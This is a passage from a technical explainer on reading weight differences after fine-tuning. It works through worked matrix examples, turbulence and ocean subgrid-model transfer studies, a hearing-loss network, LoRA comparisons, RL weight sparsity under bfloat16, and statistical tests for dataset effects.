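The small network from the first section shows this with numbers. Its base weights were 3 and 4 on the diagonal, and it answered "no" to a picture with both halves at brightness 1. Suppose someone fine-tunes it on that single picture with the label "yes". The output is the first activation minus the second, so a higher output requires the first to rise and the second to fall, and the error signal is $(-1, 1)$ for a suitable loss. One step with $\eta = 0.5$ gives

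$$\Delta W = -0.5 \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The activations become 4 and 3, and the answer changes to "yes". Both rows of $\Delta W$ are multiples of $(1, 1)$, the training picture, so someone with only the two sets of weights could work out that the picture's halves were equally bright. The matrix $\Delta W_B$ from the first section has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which are not multiples of each other, so plain gradient descent on one picture could not have produced it.

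The inference gets weaker with more data. Once the training inputs include as many independent directions as the layer has inputs, they span the whole input space, so their span rules nothing out. The coefficients still carry information, because directions that recur with consistent errors add up while others cancel. Studies of language models use singular value decomposition to look for these dominant directions. Examples that the base model already handles well have small error signals and contribute little. In a deep layer, the inputs $a_n$ are the previous layer's activations rather than the raw data.

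### What weight decay and Adam change

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion $\eta\lambda$ at each step. After $T$ steps the difference is

$$\Delta W = -\big(1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^T\big)\, W_0 \;-\; \eta \sum_n c_n\, \delta_n\, a_n^\top$$

where $c_n$ is slightly smaller for earlier steps, since decay has had longer to shrink them. The second part still lies in the span of the new inputs. The first part is a faint negative of the base weights and comes from the recipe alone. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and 100 steps, it removes about 9.5% of $W_0$. In the small network that would subtract 0.29 and 0.38 from the diagonal, not much less than the 0.5 that the picture contributed. A researcher who knows the recipe can calculate this part and remove it.

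Adam, a very common optimiser, can take ΔW out of the span. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, which by itself would leave ΔW in the span. But it also divides that average by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, separately for every weight, so ΔW may no longer be a sum of products. On its first step, Adam moves all weights with a nonzero gradient by about the same distance. For a picture $(1, 0.2)$, plain gradient descent would change each row in the proportion 1 to 0.2, and Adam's first step would change it in the proportion 1 to 1. Adam can therefore change the layer's response to the input $(0.2, -1)$, which is at right angles to the picture. If an input component is zero in every example, its weights have no gradient and still don't change, provided there is no weight decay.

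Adam also affects what a large entry in the map means. Under plain gradient descent, a weight changes a lot when its gradients add up to a large total. Under Adam, even small gradients can change a weight a lot if they keep the same sign. Both studies below trained with Adam, so the derivation doesn't describe their weight differences exactly, though it is still a reason to expect traces of the data in them.

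### Adapting a turbulence model to a new flow

Simulating the smallest eddies in a turbulent flow usually takes too much computation, so simulations use a coarse grid and add a correction, called the subgrid-scale term, for the eddies the grid misses. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks to predict this term from the coarse flow. A network trained on one flow often fails on another, and they wanted to know what has to change inside it for it to work on the new flow.

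The networks have 11 convolutional layers and work on a grid of 128 by 128 points. Each of the nine hidden layers outputs 64 channels, which are maps of activations over the grid. A separate 5 by 5 kernel connects each input channel to each output channel, so each hidden layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 kernels.

There were three pairs of flows, distinguished by their Reynolds number and forcing wavenumber. A higher Reynolds number means weaker viscosity, which allows smaller eddies. The forcing wavenumber gives the scale at which the simulation stirs the fluid, counted in waves across the domain, so low wavenumbers mean large structures.

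| Case | Base flow | Target flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No forcing, left to decay; Reynolds number 32,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4; Reynolds number 10,000 |
| 2 | Forced at wavenumber 4; Reynolds number 1,000 | Same forcing; Reynolds number 100,000 |
| 3 | Forced at wavenumber 25; Reynolds number 20,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4; same Reynolds number |

The researchers trained each base network on 2,000 snapshots of the base flow. They then retrained selected layers on 200 snapshots of the target flow and froze the others. They tried each hidden layer alone, every pair and every set of three. For an offline test, they correlated the predicted subgrid term with the true one. For an online test, they ran the network inside the coarse simulation and compared its energy at each wavenumber with that of a fine-grid simulation.

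Re-training layer 2 alone gave the best offline result in Cases 2 and 3. In Case 1, re-training layers 2 and 5 together did best, though layer 2 alone gave most of the improvement. Online, the re-trained networks did almost as well as networks trained from scratch on 2,000 snapshots of the target flow. The layer 2 results went against the usual advice to re-train the layers nearest the output, which comes mostly from experience with classifying photographs.

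In Cases 2 and 3, every layer except layer 2 was frozen, so the weight difference is zero outside that layer. Any changes that adapted the network to the new flow must therefore be in layer 2's 4,096 kernels and its biases.

### From kernels to filters

Subel and colleagues subtracted each base kernel from the re-trained kernel in the same position and ranked the 4,096 differences by Frobenius norm. They report that viewing the top-ranked kernels as raw 5 by 5 grids gave no meaningful physical understanding. A kernel's effect on large or small structures depends on how its 25 entries combine, which is hard to see in a grid of positive and negative numbers.

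A kernel with three entries in a row shows the difficulty. Its response to a constant pattern (1, 1, 1, …), the largest possible structure, is the sum of its entries. Its response to an alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, …), the smallest structure that fits on the grid, is the middle entry minus the two outer entries, up to sign.

| | Entries | Response to constant pattern | Response to alternating pattern |
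|---|---|---|---|
| Before re-training | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Difference | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| After re-training | (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The kernel started as a high-pass filter, which lets small structures through and blocks large ones, and ended as a low-pass filter, which does roughly the opposite. A band-pass filter lets mid-sized structures through. A Gabor filter, which also appears in these networks, responds to waves of a particular size and direction.

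The Fourier transform gives the response at every wavenumber. It writes a map as a sum of waves, and turns the sliding of a kernel over the map into ordinary multiplication. If $K$ is the kernel, padded with zeros from 5 by 5 to 128 by 128, and $g$ is the incoming map, then

$$K * g = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\hat K \odot \hat g\big)$$

where $*$ is the sliding operation, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, hats mark transformed quantities and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The size of $\hat K$ at a given wavenumber is the factor by which the kernel strengthens or weakens waves of that size.

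The transform adds no information, since all 16,384 values of $\hat K$ are computed from the same 25 weights. It doesn't change the ranking either, because by Parseval's theorem the norms Subel and colleagues calculated after the transform are the norms of the raw differences multiplied by a constant. A kernel this small also can't separate neighbouring wavenumbers sharply. For example, averaging over five grid points in a row lets through about three quarters of a wave's amplitude at wavenumber 10 and about a quarter at wavenumber 20.

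### What changed in layers 2 and 10

Subel and colleagues found that, in every case and in both layers they examined, a few kernels had changed far more than the rest. They plotted the spectra of the four most-changed kernels in each layer.

In layer 2, re-training turned almost inactive kernels into clear low-pass filters, except for the fourth kernel in Case 1, which became something more complex. In layer 10, the last hidden layer, the top four kernels went from inactive or complex filters to other complex ones. These were often less coherent, although some were recognisably band-pass or high-pass.

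The researchers then checked that the kernels behaved as their spectra suggested. They fed the same target-flow inputs to the network before and after re-training and compared the activations. A new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed the activations only at wavenumbers up to about 20, which fits the rough calculation above. The most-changed kernel in layer 10 changed them mainly at high wavenumbers. The researchers compared activations both before and after ReLU, because ReLU can move energy from one wavenumber to another. ReLU made little difference in the layer 2 example and some in the layer 10 example. Over whole layers, it was important only in Case 1.

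Their explanation for why layer 2 was the better choice is that layer 10 failed to learn the low-pass filters that the new flow required. In all three cases, the target flow's subgrid term differed from the base flow's at large scales (low wavenumbers). Re-training layer 2 changed the average spectrum of the last hidden layer at most wavenumbers, including the low ones. Re-training layer 10 hardly changed it at all in Case 1 and hardly changed it below wavenumber 10 in Cases 2 and 3.

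A 5 by 5 kernel can average as well in layer 10 as in layer 2, so layer 10's failure probably stems from the training. To investigate, Subel and colleagues shifted one layer's weights in two random directions and calculated the loss on the target flow. The resulting loss surface was smooth and low for the shallow layers but much higher for the deep ones. The loss also fell fastest when they re-trained layer 2. These results make layer 10's failure less surprising, but the researchers acknowledge that no complete theory explains which layers learn which scales.

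The online results only partly fit this explanation. In Case 1, re-training layer 10 was no better than leaving the base network alone. In Case 3, re-training layer 10 still closed the gap, although it was the worst layer to re-train and the subgrid term had gained large-scale structure. In Case 2, layer 7 was the worst. The researchers attribute this to the changes being mostly at smaller scales, which deeper layers can also learn. So layer 10 tends not to learn large scales in these networks, and how much this hurts the online results depends on the flow.

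### Why the shared start matters

All of this relies on the kernel from channel 12 to channel 30 being the same kernel before and after re-training. Because the researchers froze the other layers, channel 12 still delivers the same map for a given snapshot, and channel 30 still feeds the same kernels in layer 3. The change in what layer 2 computes is then exactly ΔW applied to its input. If earlier layers had trained as well, the input would have changed from $a$ to $a'$, and the total change would have been

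$$W'a' - Wa = \Delta W\, a + W'(a' - a)$$

with $W'$ for the fine-tuned weights. A map of ΔW shows only the first of these two terms.

The networks that Subel and colleagues trained from scratch on the target flows would have needed alignment before their weights were compared. Without it, almost every entry would have differed, so the comparison could not have supported even the claim that only a few kernels changed.

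### Can four kernels stand for a layer?

Four kernels are about 0.1% of the layer. If each of them changed ten times as much as each of the other 4,092, they would still account for only about 9% of the squared norm of ΔW. To account for half, they would need to have changed 32 times as much. According to the main text, the top few changed much more than the rest, but it gives no figure for their share. Each output channel also adds up the results of 64 kernels, so 64 small changes in the same direction may outweigh a large one.

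The norm of a difference is an imperfect guide to its importance. A large change to a kernel has little effect if the activations in its input channel are close to zero. The norm also depends on how each channel is scaled, even when the networks start from the same weights. In a ReLU network, you can double the weights and bias of one channel of layer 2 and halve the next layer's weights from that channel without changing the output. Doing this in both networks would double the differences for all 64 kernels leading into that channel, and some of them might enter the top four. Dividing each difference by the norm of the base kernel would remove this dependence, but would favour kernels that started near zero.

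Subel and colleagues justify looking at a few kernels by citing lazy training, in which a network with far more weights than it needs adapts while its weights stay close to their starting values. Lazy training explains why the changes are small overall, but it doesn't by itself explain why a few kernels should move much further than the others, or guarantee that those few account for the network's adaptation.

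The check on activations shows that a new low-pass kernel does what its spectrum suggests, and the freezing experiment shows that changes in layer 2 are enough to produce the improvement. Neither shows that the four kernels are responsible for it. A direct test would copy only those four into the base network and rerun the simulation, then restore their old values in the re-trained network and run it again. The main text describes no such test. The low-pass filters are a plausible account of what the network learned, but somewhat less than the "full explanation" the paper claims.

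The researchers caution that some or all of their findings, including the best layer to re-train, are likely specific to these flows and this architecture. The analysis might need to be modified for networks with pooling or fully connected layers, and for flows that differ from place to place, such as ocean circulation. For such flows, they suggest using wavelets or other functions instead of Fourier waves.

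### All the kernels in an ocean model

Two years later, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) avoided the selection problem by looking at every kernel in the layer. The study used a simplified ocean with two layers of water. The base flow had roughly round eddies, and the three target flows had, respectively, larger eddies, three jets (narrow bands of fast current) and four jets. The network had nine convolutional layers, most of which again had 4,096 kernels of size 5 by 5. The researchers re-trained only layer 2, with 2% or 10% of the target data.

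Each cell in the table gives two results for the lower layer of water. The first is the correlation between the predicted and the true subgrid term. The second is the error in the predicted spectrum, in the paper's scaled units, where lower is better.

| Target flow | Trained from scratch on target | Base network, unchanged | Layer 2 re-trained, 2% of data | Layer 2 re-trained, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
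| Larger eddies | 0.991; 0.23 | 0.991; 2.93 | 0.993; 0.15 | 0.993; 0.15 |
| Three jets | 0.923; 0.83 | 0.634; 5.29 | 0.891; 1.07 | 0.895; 1.04 |
| Four jets | 0.960; 0.76 | 0.835; 6.68 | 0.931; 1.06 | 0.938; 1.03 |

For the larger eddies, the unchanged base network already had a correlation of 0.991, but its spectrum was badly wrong. Correlation ignores overall size, so a network can still score highly if it predicts the right pattern at the wrong strength. Darman and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar flows, the base network's activations were too weak from the early layers onwards. Re-training layer 2 raised the activations slightly in that layer, and the correction carried through to the output.

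To see how the kernels had done this, the researchers first sorted the spectra of layer 2's kernels into clusters. They found low-pass, high-pass and Gabor filters for all four flows, whether the flow was made of eddies or jets. This fits Hassanzadeh's broader claim, in *Explainable deep learning for fluid dynamics using a Fourier-wavelet analysis framework*, that the millions of weights in many such networks reduce to a few classes of known filters. But because the same types of filter appear for all four flows, a list of a network's filters doesn't show which flow it was trained on, and its change from the base network is more informative.

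Darman and colleagues next found the dominant wavenumber of each of the 4,096 kernels, the one at which the kernel responds most strongly, before and after re-training. They then separated the kernels whose dominant wavenumber changed from those whose dominant wavenumber stayed the same. The paper shows both groups as histograms without giving totals, so it is unclear which group was larger. The peak response grew on average in the kernels whose dominant wavenumber stayed the same. Many of the others shifted towards lower wavenumbers, which correspond to larger structures.

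Counting all the kernels equally, however weak they are or however little they changed, can make a trivial change look large. For example, the three-entry kernel (−0.01, 0.5, −0.01) responds with 0.48 to the constant pattern and 0.52 to the alternating one, so its dominant wavenumber is the highest possible. If the kernel changes to (0.01, 0.5, 0.01), the two responses swap and the dominant wavenumber falls from the highest possible value to the lowest, although the filter does practically the same as before. Weighting the histogram by the size of each kernel's change would guard against this.

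Darman and colleagues caution that some kernels have several strong peaks, while their method records only the highest. They also note that the method ignores direction. It counts a filter for north–south variation and one for east–west variation as the same if their wavenumbers are equal. This could matter for the jets, which run east to west. In the online tests, the simulation's own numerical damping may have hidden part of the benefit. For the three jets, the base network and the re-trained one reproduced the energy spectrum equally well.

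Both studies found that adapting layer 2 to a new flow involved strengthening its response to large structures. One examined the four largest changes and the other all 4,096 kernels, which makes it less likely that the result comes from the choice of kernels. The studies are not independent, however, because Hassanzadeh and Chattopadhyay worked on both and the networks are closely related. Darman and colleagues re-trained only layer 2, so their results do not show whether a deep layer would have failed on the ocean flows as layer 10 did in Case 1.

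## Does the layer that changed most hold what was learned?

Subel and colleagues could tell where their turbulence networks had adapted because they had frozen every layer except the ones they re-trained. Most fine-tuning changes all the layers at once, so researchers often use a single number per layer, such as the relative displacement, to measure how far its weights moved. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these numbers form a layer profile. A layer can move a long way for reasons unrelated to the new data, and a small movement can matter a great deal, so the highest point in the profile may not be where the network stored what it learned.

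Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021) used such profiles in *WeightScale* to study how image classifiers learn. After each pass through the training data, they added up the absolute changes in a layer's weights and divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers changed less than the earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the later layers changed more. They suggest that harder tasks make more use of the later layers. But they consider photographs of house numbers the simplest of their three tasks, and there they describe the change increasing gradually through the layers, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Their measure also records how much the weights move on each pass, not how far they end up from where they started. A weight that alternates between 1 and 1.1 changes by about 10% on every pass and can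 end up where it began.

### Adapting to simulated hearing loss

*Deep Neural Network Model of Hearing-Impaired Speech-in-Noise Perception* (Haro, Smalt and colleagues, 2020) studies how the brain might compensate for a damaged ear. An existing model of the cochlea simulated the ear by turning each recording into a neurogram, a picture of how strongly the auditory nerve fires at each of 128 frequencies over time. A network with five convolutional and five fully connected layers stood in for the brain and had to recognise spoken digits in background noise.

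The researchers first trained a baseline network on 250,000 neurograms from a healthy ear. They then continued its training in three ways:

| Condition | Data in the second phase | Layers free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Normal hearing | All |
| Unconstrained adaptation | Impaired hearing | All |
| Constrained adaptation | Impaired hearing | Last one only |

They based the layer profile on the most severe impairment, which combined a loss of high frequencies with two kinds of damage that an ordinary hearing test doesn't detect. They repeated the procedure ten times, each with a different random split of the data (a "fold") into training, validation and test sets, and averaged the results.

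When all the layers were free to change, the first convolutional layer changed most. The researchers conclude that changes in the first stages of processing after the auditory nerve appear to help the network. They add that humans may not be able to adapt at such an early stage.

Their measure, the normalised mean difference, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{P_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\right|$$

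where $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the layer's current weights, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same layer's weights in the baseline network. As printed, this formula does not measure how far the weights moved, because it compares each weight with the layer's average rather than with its own earlier value. A layer that hasn't moved at all would score about 0.8 if its weights follow a bell curve. Take a layer with just two weights, −1 and 1. Its score is 1, and if the two weights swap values its score is still 1, although both have moved by 2. Replacing $\mu_B$ with each weight's own baseline value would give 0 before the swap and 2 after it.

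The researchers may have computed this second version and printed the first. They report that the frozen layers showed no change under constrained adaptation, but this doesn't show which formula they used, because a frozen layer's curve would be flat under either one, whether at 0.8 or at 0. If they did use the printed formula, a high score for the first layer would mainly mean that its weights had spread out.

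### What the control can remove

The control network is the best feature of this design because it shows how far each layer drifts without any hearing loss. It had the same starting weights, optimiser and amount of further training as the adapted networks. Haro and colleagues plot the control next to the other two conditions, but they don't subtract its drift or give figures for individual layers, so their text doesn't establish how much the first layer changed beyond that drift.

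Subtracting one profile from the other isn't quite right either, because it can understate the effect of the new data. Suppose a layer moves a distance of 5 in the adapted network and 3 in the control, a difference of 2. If the drift and the effect of the new data point in unrelated directions, they are roughly at right angles, so their squared lengths add. The effect of the data is then about $\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$, twice the difference. A layer with a lot of drift can therefore have a smaller difference than another layer even if the data changed it more.

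Whatever remains is also not specific to hearing loss. The researchers made the first phase just long enough for the baseline to reach its peak accuracy, so the control kept training on a task it had already learned. The adapted networks started the second phase with about 40% accuracy on impaired neurograms, even when the speech was as loud as the noise. Any unfamiliar data would have produced large errors and might have changed the first layer in the same way. A second control, trained on normal hearing with a new kind of background noise, could test this.

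The ten folds show how much the results vary with the split of the data. They don't help with this problem, because a bias that affects every fold equally doesn't widen the error bars.

### What else moves a layer's weights

The number of steps and the learning rate together limit how far a weight can move. With 256 neurograms per batch, the second phase of 250,000 neurograms took about 977 steps. Haro and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at each step. A weight that always moves in the same direction can move almost 1 in total, while one that moves up and down at random ends up about 0.03 from its start.

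Weight decay can have a large effect when used with Adam. In plain gradient descent, the study's decay setting of 0.001 would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% over those 977 steps. But the standard Adam in PyTorch, the software library the study used, adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling it. If the data provide almost no gradient for a weight, Adam enlarges the decay to a full-sized step. A weight of 0.05 could then shrink to zero in about 50 steps, even if it has no bearing on the task.

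The size of a layer affects its score as well. The Frobenius norm of the change grows with the number of weights, even if each weight moves by the same amount. Dividing by the layer's own norm removes this effect but gives higher scores to layers with smaller weights. Common initialisation schemes give smaller weights to layers whose units have more inputs, for example around 0.1 for 100 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. If Adam moves every weight by 0.005, the layer with 100 inputs per unit changes by 5% and the one with 10,000 changes by 50%.

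Batch normalisation makes even the relative displacement depend on an arbitrary scale. If a layer's output is normalised, multiplying its weights by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so $L(cW) = L(W)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $W$ gives

$$\nabla L(cW) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(W)$$

Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the layer's step is twice as long and its weights are half as large, so its relative change is four times as great. Two networks that compute the same function can have quite different layer profiles after one step on the same data.

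### How much of the benefit is just scale?

The scale of a layer's weights can also be useful in itself. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied the common practice of training a network on ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuning it on medical images. One task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. With the full dataset, ResNet50 reached an AUC of 96.7% starting from pretrained weights and 96.4% starting from random weights.

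Pretrained weights contain features, such as edge detectors, but they also have a particular mean and variance in each layer. To separate the two, the researchers removed the features by filling each layer with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as its pretrained weights.

| Start | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
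| Random weights at pretrained scale | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Pretrained weights | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone provided 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points gained from pretraining. With 100,000 images, pretraining gave almost no gain. The networks with the pretrained scale also learned faster than those with ordinary random weights. Someone who saw only the pretrained network's better result could easily have credited all of the improvement to features learned from photographs.

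*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) later found that pretraining on a larger scale improved results on mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions. So the pattern of small benefits in the retina experiments doesn't always hold, although this doesn't contradict the earlier finding about scale.

Raghu and colleagues also copied the pretrained weights into only the first few layers, filled the rest with random numbers and trained the whole network on the retina task. They call this weight transfusion. Copying just the first convolutional layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. Yet in ResNet50, the first layer's activations changed less during fine-tuning than those of any other layer.

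The first layer of ResNet50 also changed little when it started from random weights, so little change doesn't prove that a layer's features are useful either. The researchers attribute this to the network being much larger than the task required. In a smaller network, training changed the first layer far more and even erased some of its pretrained Gabor filters.

### Do explanations improve a model's attention?

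Claims about particular parts of a language model raise the same difficulty. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. One version learned to give only the scores, and the other also learned to explain them. The explanations improved the ratings. To find out why, they compared the two versions' LoRA weights and reported that the query matrices in the attention layers differed most. They inferred that explanations mainly affect the model's ability to attend to relevant parts of the input.

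The paper doesn't specify whether the comparison uses LoRA's two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, or their product $\Delta W = BA$, and this matters because many pairs of factors have the same product. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

The fine-tuning step worked out for the small network in the previous section can be written in two ways, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

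The two versions of $B$ are 0.71 apart, and so are the two versions of $A$, although the fine-tuned networks are identical. Shah and colleagues used factors of rank 16, so $R$ has 256 entries to choose. LoRA training also usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so unless two runs share a seed, their $A$ matrices differ before training begins. Therefore, only the products of $B$ and $A$ can be compared safely.

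Even if the researchers did compare products, the ranking of the matrices is less clear than it seems. Across six datasets and three qualities, the query matrices had the largest difference in 12 of 18 cases, and the feed-forward layers had the largest in the other six. The ranking also depends on matrix size. In Mistral-7B, the key and value matrices each have a quarter as many entries as the query matrix, so an equal change per entry would give them half the Frobenius norm. Their norms were more than half that of the query matrices in all 18 cases, so unless the published norms are already corrected for size, the keys and values changed more per entry than the queries.

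A change in the queries doesn't have a clear meaning on its own either, since doubling all the queries has the same effect on attention as doubling all the keys. A larger query matrix could make attention sharper without directing it to more relevant words. Shah and colleagues don't report measuring which words either model attended to.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on that interpretation. They replaced the explanations with words drawn at random from all the explanations, in proportion to how often each word occurred. On conversations rated by experts, the mean squared error for naturalness was 0.0175 without explanations, 0.0141 with random words and 0.0117 with real explanations, so more than half the improvement didn't require coherent explanations. They compared the weights only of models trained with real explanations or none. If random words change the query matrices just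 as much, the change isn't good evidence of better reasoning about the input. The model trained with explanations also had more to learn, because it had to write whole passages of text while the other wrote only a score.

### Why does reinforcement learning change so few weights?

Numerical precision can determine whether a weight appears to have changed at all. This matters for *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. In this training, a model typically generates answers and learns to favour those that score well, but the paper also included methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates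 example answers.

"Unchanged" here meant a difference of at most 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in one mathematics model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in another. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the comparison with a test adapted to the number format and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The exact percentages therefore depend on how "unchanged" is defined, but the contrast between the two training methods holds.

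The bfloat16 number format keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by half that distance before its stored value changes. At the learning rate Mukherjee and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.0000005, that takes about 120 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the scarcity of visible changes to coarse rounding combined with low learning rates. However, its analysis concerns single steps. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up, so rounding at each step doesn't fully explain why so many weights look the same after thousands of steps.

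Mukherjee and colleagues favour a different explanation. If a model trains on answers that it was already likely to give, the error signals are small and little needs to change. Two of their comparisons support this:

- Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged.
- Learning from preferences between answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

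So the data seem to matter more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. Removing a penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, against 69.8% with the penalty). But several of these comparisons use published models whose training differed in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control everything. The two explanations are also compatible, because the updates that rounding hides are the small or inconsistent ones. An experiment that used equal learning rates and numbers of steps, and saved the final weights at full precision, would help separate them.

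These results make a layer profile hard to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread almost evenly over the layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most fall in the middle layers. Both count changed weights, and that count depends on the weights' initial size because bfloat16 is coarser for larger numbers. The one exception to Mukherjee and colleagues' even pattern was the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Their scale factors are typically larger than other weights. A factor of 1 would have to rise by about 0.004 before its bfloat16 value changed, which takes nearly 8,000 steps at the learning rate above. Rounding alone may therefore make these layers look unchanged.

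The positions of the changed weights are also a limited guide to the data. Two runs that differed only in their seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, 1.65 times the 37% expected by chance. Two runs on different datasets shared 1.8 times as many as expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the base model contains a partly reusable set of weights for such training. Some of the overlap could also arise because small weights register a change more easily in every run from the same base.

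### Restoring or transplanting a layer

The direct test used on the four turbulence kernels in the previous section also works on a whole layer. To test whether a layer's change is necessary for the new skill, a researcher can restore the layer's base weights in the fine-tuned network and measure how much of the skill disappears. To test whether the change is sufficient, the researcher can transplant the fine-tuned layer into the base network and measure how much of the skill appears.

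The two tests can disagree. Imagine a network that multiplies its input by one weight in the first layer and another in the second. Both weights are 1 in the base network and 2 after fine-tuning. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 4, and it is 2 if only one of the layers has its new weight. Suppose the skill consists of answering "yes", which happens when the output is above some threshold:

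| Threshold | Base network (output 1) | Only one layer fine-tuned (output 2) | Both layers fine-tuned (output 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 1.5, restoring either layer leaves the skill intact, so neither seems necessary, yet transplanting either one is enough to produce the skill. With a threshold of 3, restoring either layer destroys the skill, and transplanting either one fails to produce it. The layer profile is the same in both cases. Researchers should therefore run both tests, on groups of layers as well as single ones.

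Restoring a layer's base weights can also damage the network as a whole, because the later layers have adapted to the new activations. If accuracy on the old task falls as well, the test hasn't isolated the new skill. A useful comparison is a random change of the same size to the same layer. If that does as much harm as restoring the base weights, the direction of ΔW in that layer can't be what mattered.

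In the hearing network, the test would be to put the normal-hearing weights back into the first convolutional layer of the adapted network and measure its accuracy on impaired neurograms. A transplant would copy the adapted first layer into the baseline. Haro and colleagues report neither experiment. Their constrained condition does show that changing the last layer alone was not enough, because accuracy soon levelled off. When all the layers could change, the network matched the normal-hearing network after about a million neurograms with speech and noise equally loud. In much heavier noise, neither the constrained nor the unconstrained network fully recovered. Eight layers besides the first might therefore explain the better result.

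The LoRA models would be easier to test, since the additions to each matrix are stored separately. One could swap the query additions between the models trained with and without explanations and see whether the better ratings follow the additions.

Some experiments resemble these tests but include further training. Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models scored as well as or better than the originals on every test they report, and 94.0% of the weights matched in one experiment and 90.5% in the other. Training the selected weights was therefore enough to learn the skill, but those weights were scattered over all the layers, so the result doesn't show that any one layer holds it. Weight transfusion also trains the network after the transplant, so the other layers can adjust. Raghu and colleagues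 found that combining pretrained early layers with random later ones did no harm once the later layers had trained. A layer that seems replaceable after such training may still be essential if the network isn't trained further.

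## How much of the difference comes from the dataset, and how much from the run?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed by training overlapped about as much between two runs on different datasets (1.8 times the overlap expected by chance) as between two runs with different seeds (1.65 times). One pair of each kind is too few to show whether the dataset made any difference, because two other seeds might have given 1.4 or 1.9. Any comparison of one network per dataset has the same problem.

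The way out is to train several networks on each dataset, all from their own random starts, and compare every pair. Two networks that share a dataset differ only because of the run, meaning the random start and the order of the batches. Two networks with different datasets differ for those reasons and also because of the data. The mean dissimilarity within datasets is therefore the baseline, and the effect of the dataset is what remains after subtracting it:

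$$\Delta = \bar{D}_{\text{between}} - \bar{D}_{\text{within}}$$

If alignment makes all networks look somewhat alike, it lowers both averages, so much of that bias cancels. But every run has to use the same training recipe. If the networks for one dataset were trained twice as long, Δ would include the effect of longer training.

### Why pairs are not separate measurements

Two networks trained on digits and two trained on clothing form six pairs, two within a dataset and four between datasets. If one digit network trains badly, it distorts three of the six pairs. Because the pairs share networks, they carry less information than six independent measurements would.

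The error from treating pairs of networks as independent grows with the number of runs. Suppose each network has a quirk that adds a fixed amount to its dissimilarity to every other network. Ten networks form 45 pairs but have only ten independent quirks. A standard error that assumes independent pairs would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10-1} = 3$.

An honest interval comes from deleting whole runs, a method known as the jackknife. The researcher removes one network with all its pairs, recalculates Δ, puts the network back and removes the next. With $n_g$ runs on dataset $g$, the variance of Δ is estimated as

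$$\sum_g \frac{n_g - 1}{n_g} \sum_{r} \big(\Delta_{g,-r} - \bar\Delta_g\big)^2$$

where $\Delta_{g,-r}$ is the value without run $r$ and $\bar\Delta_g$ is the mean of these values. The factor in front looks large, but two calculations that share nearly all their networks give nearly the same answer, and the factor makes up for that. For an ordinary average of $n$ numbers, the formula gives exactly the usual standard error.

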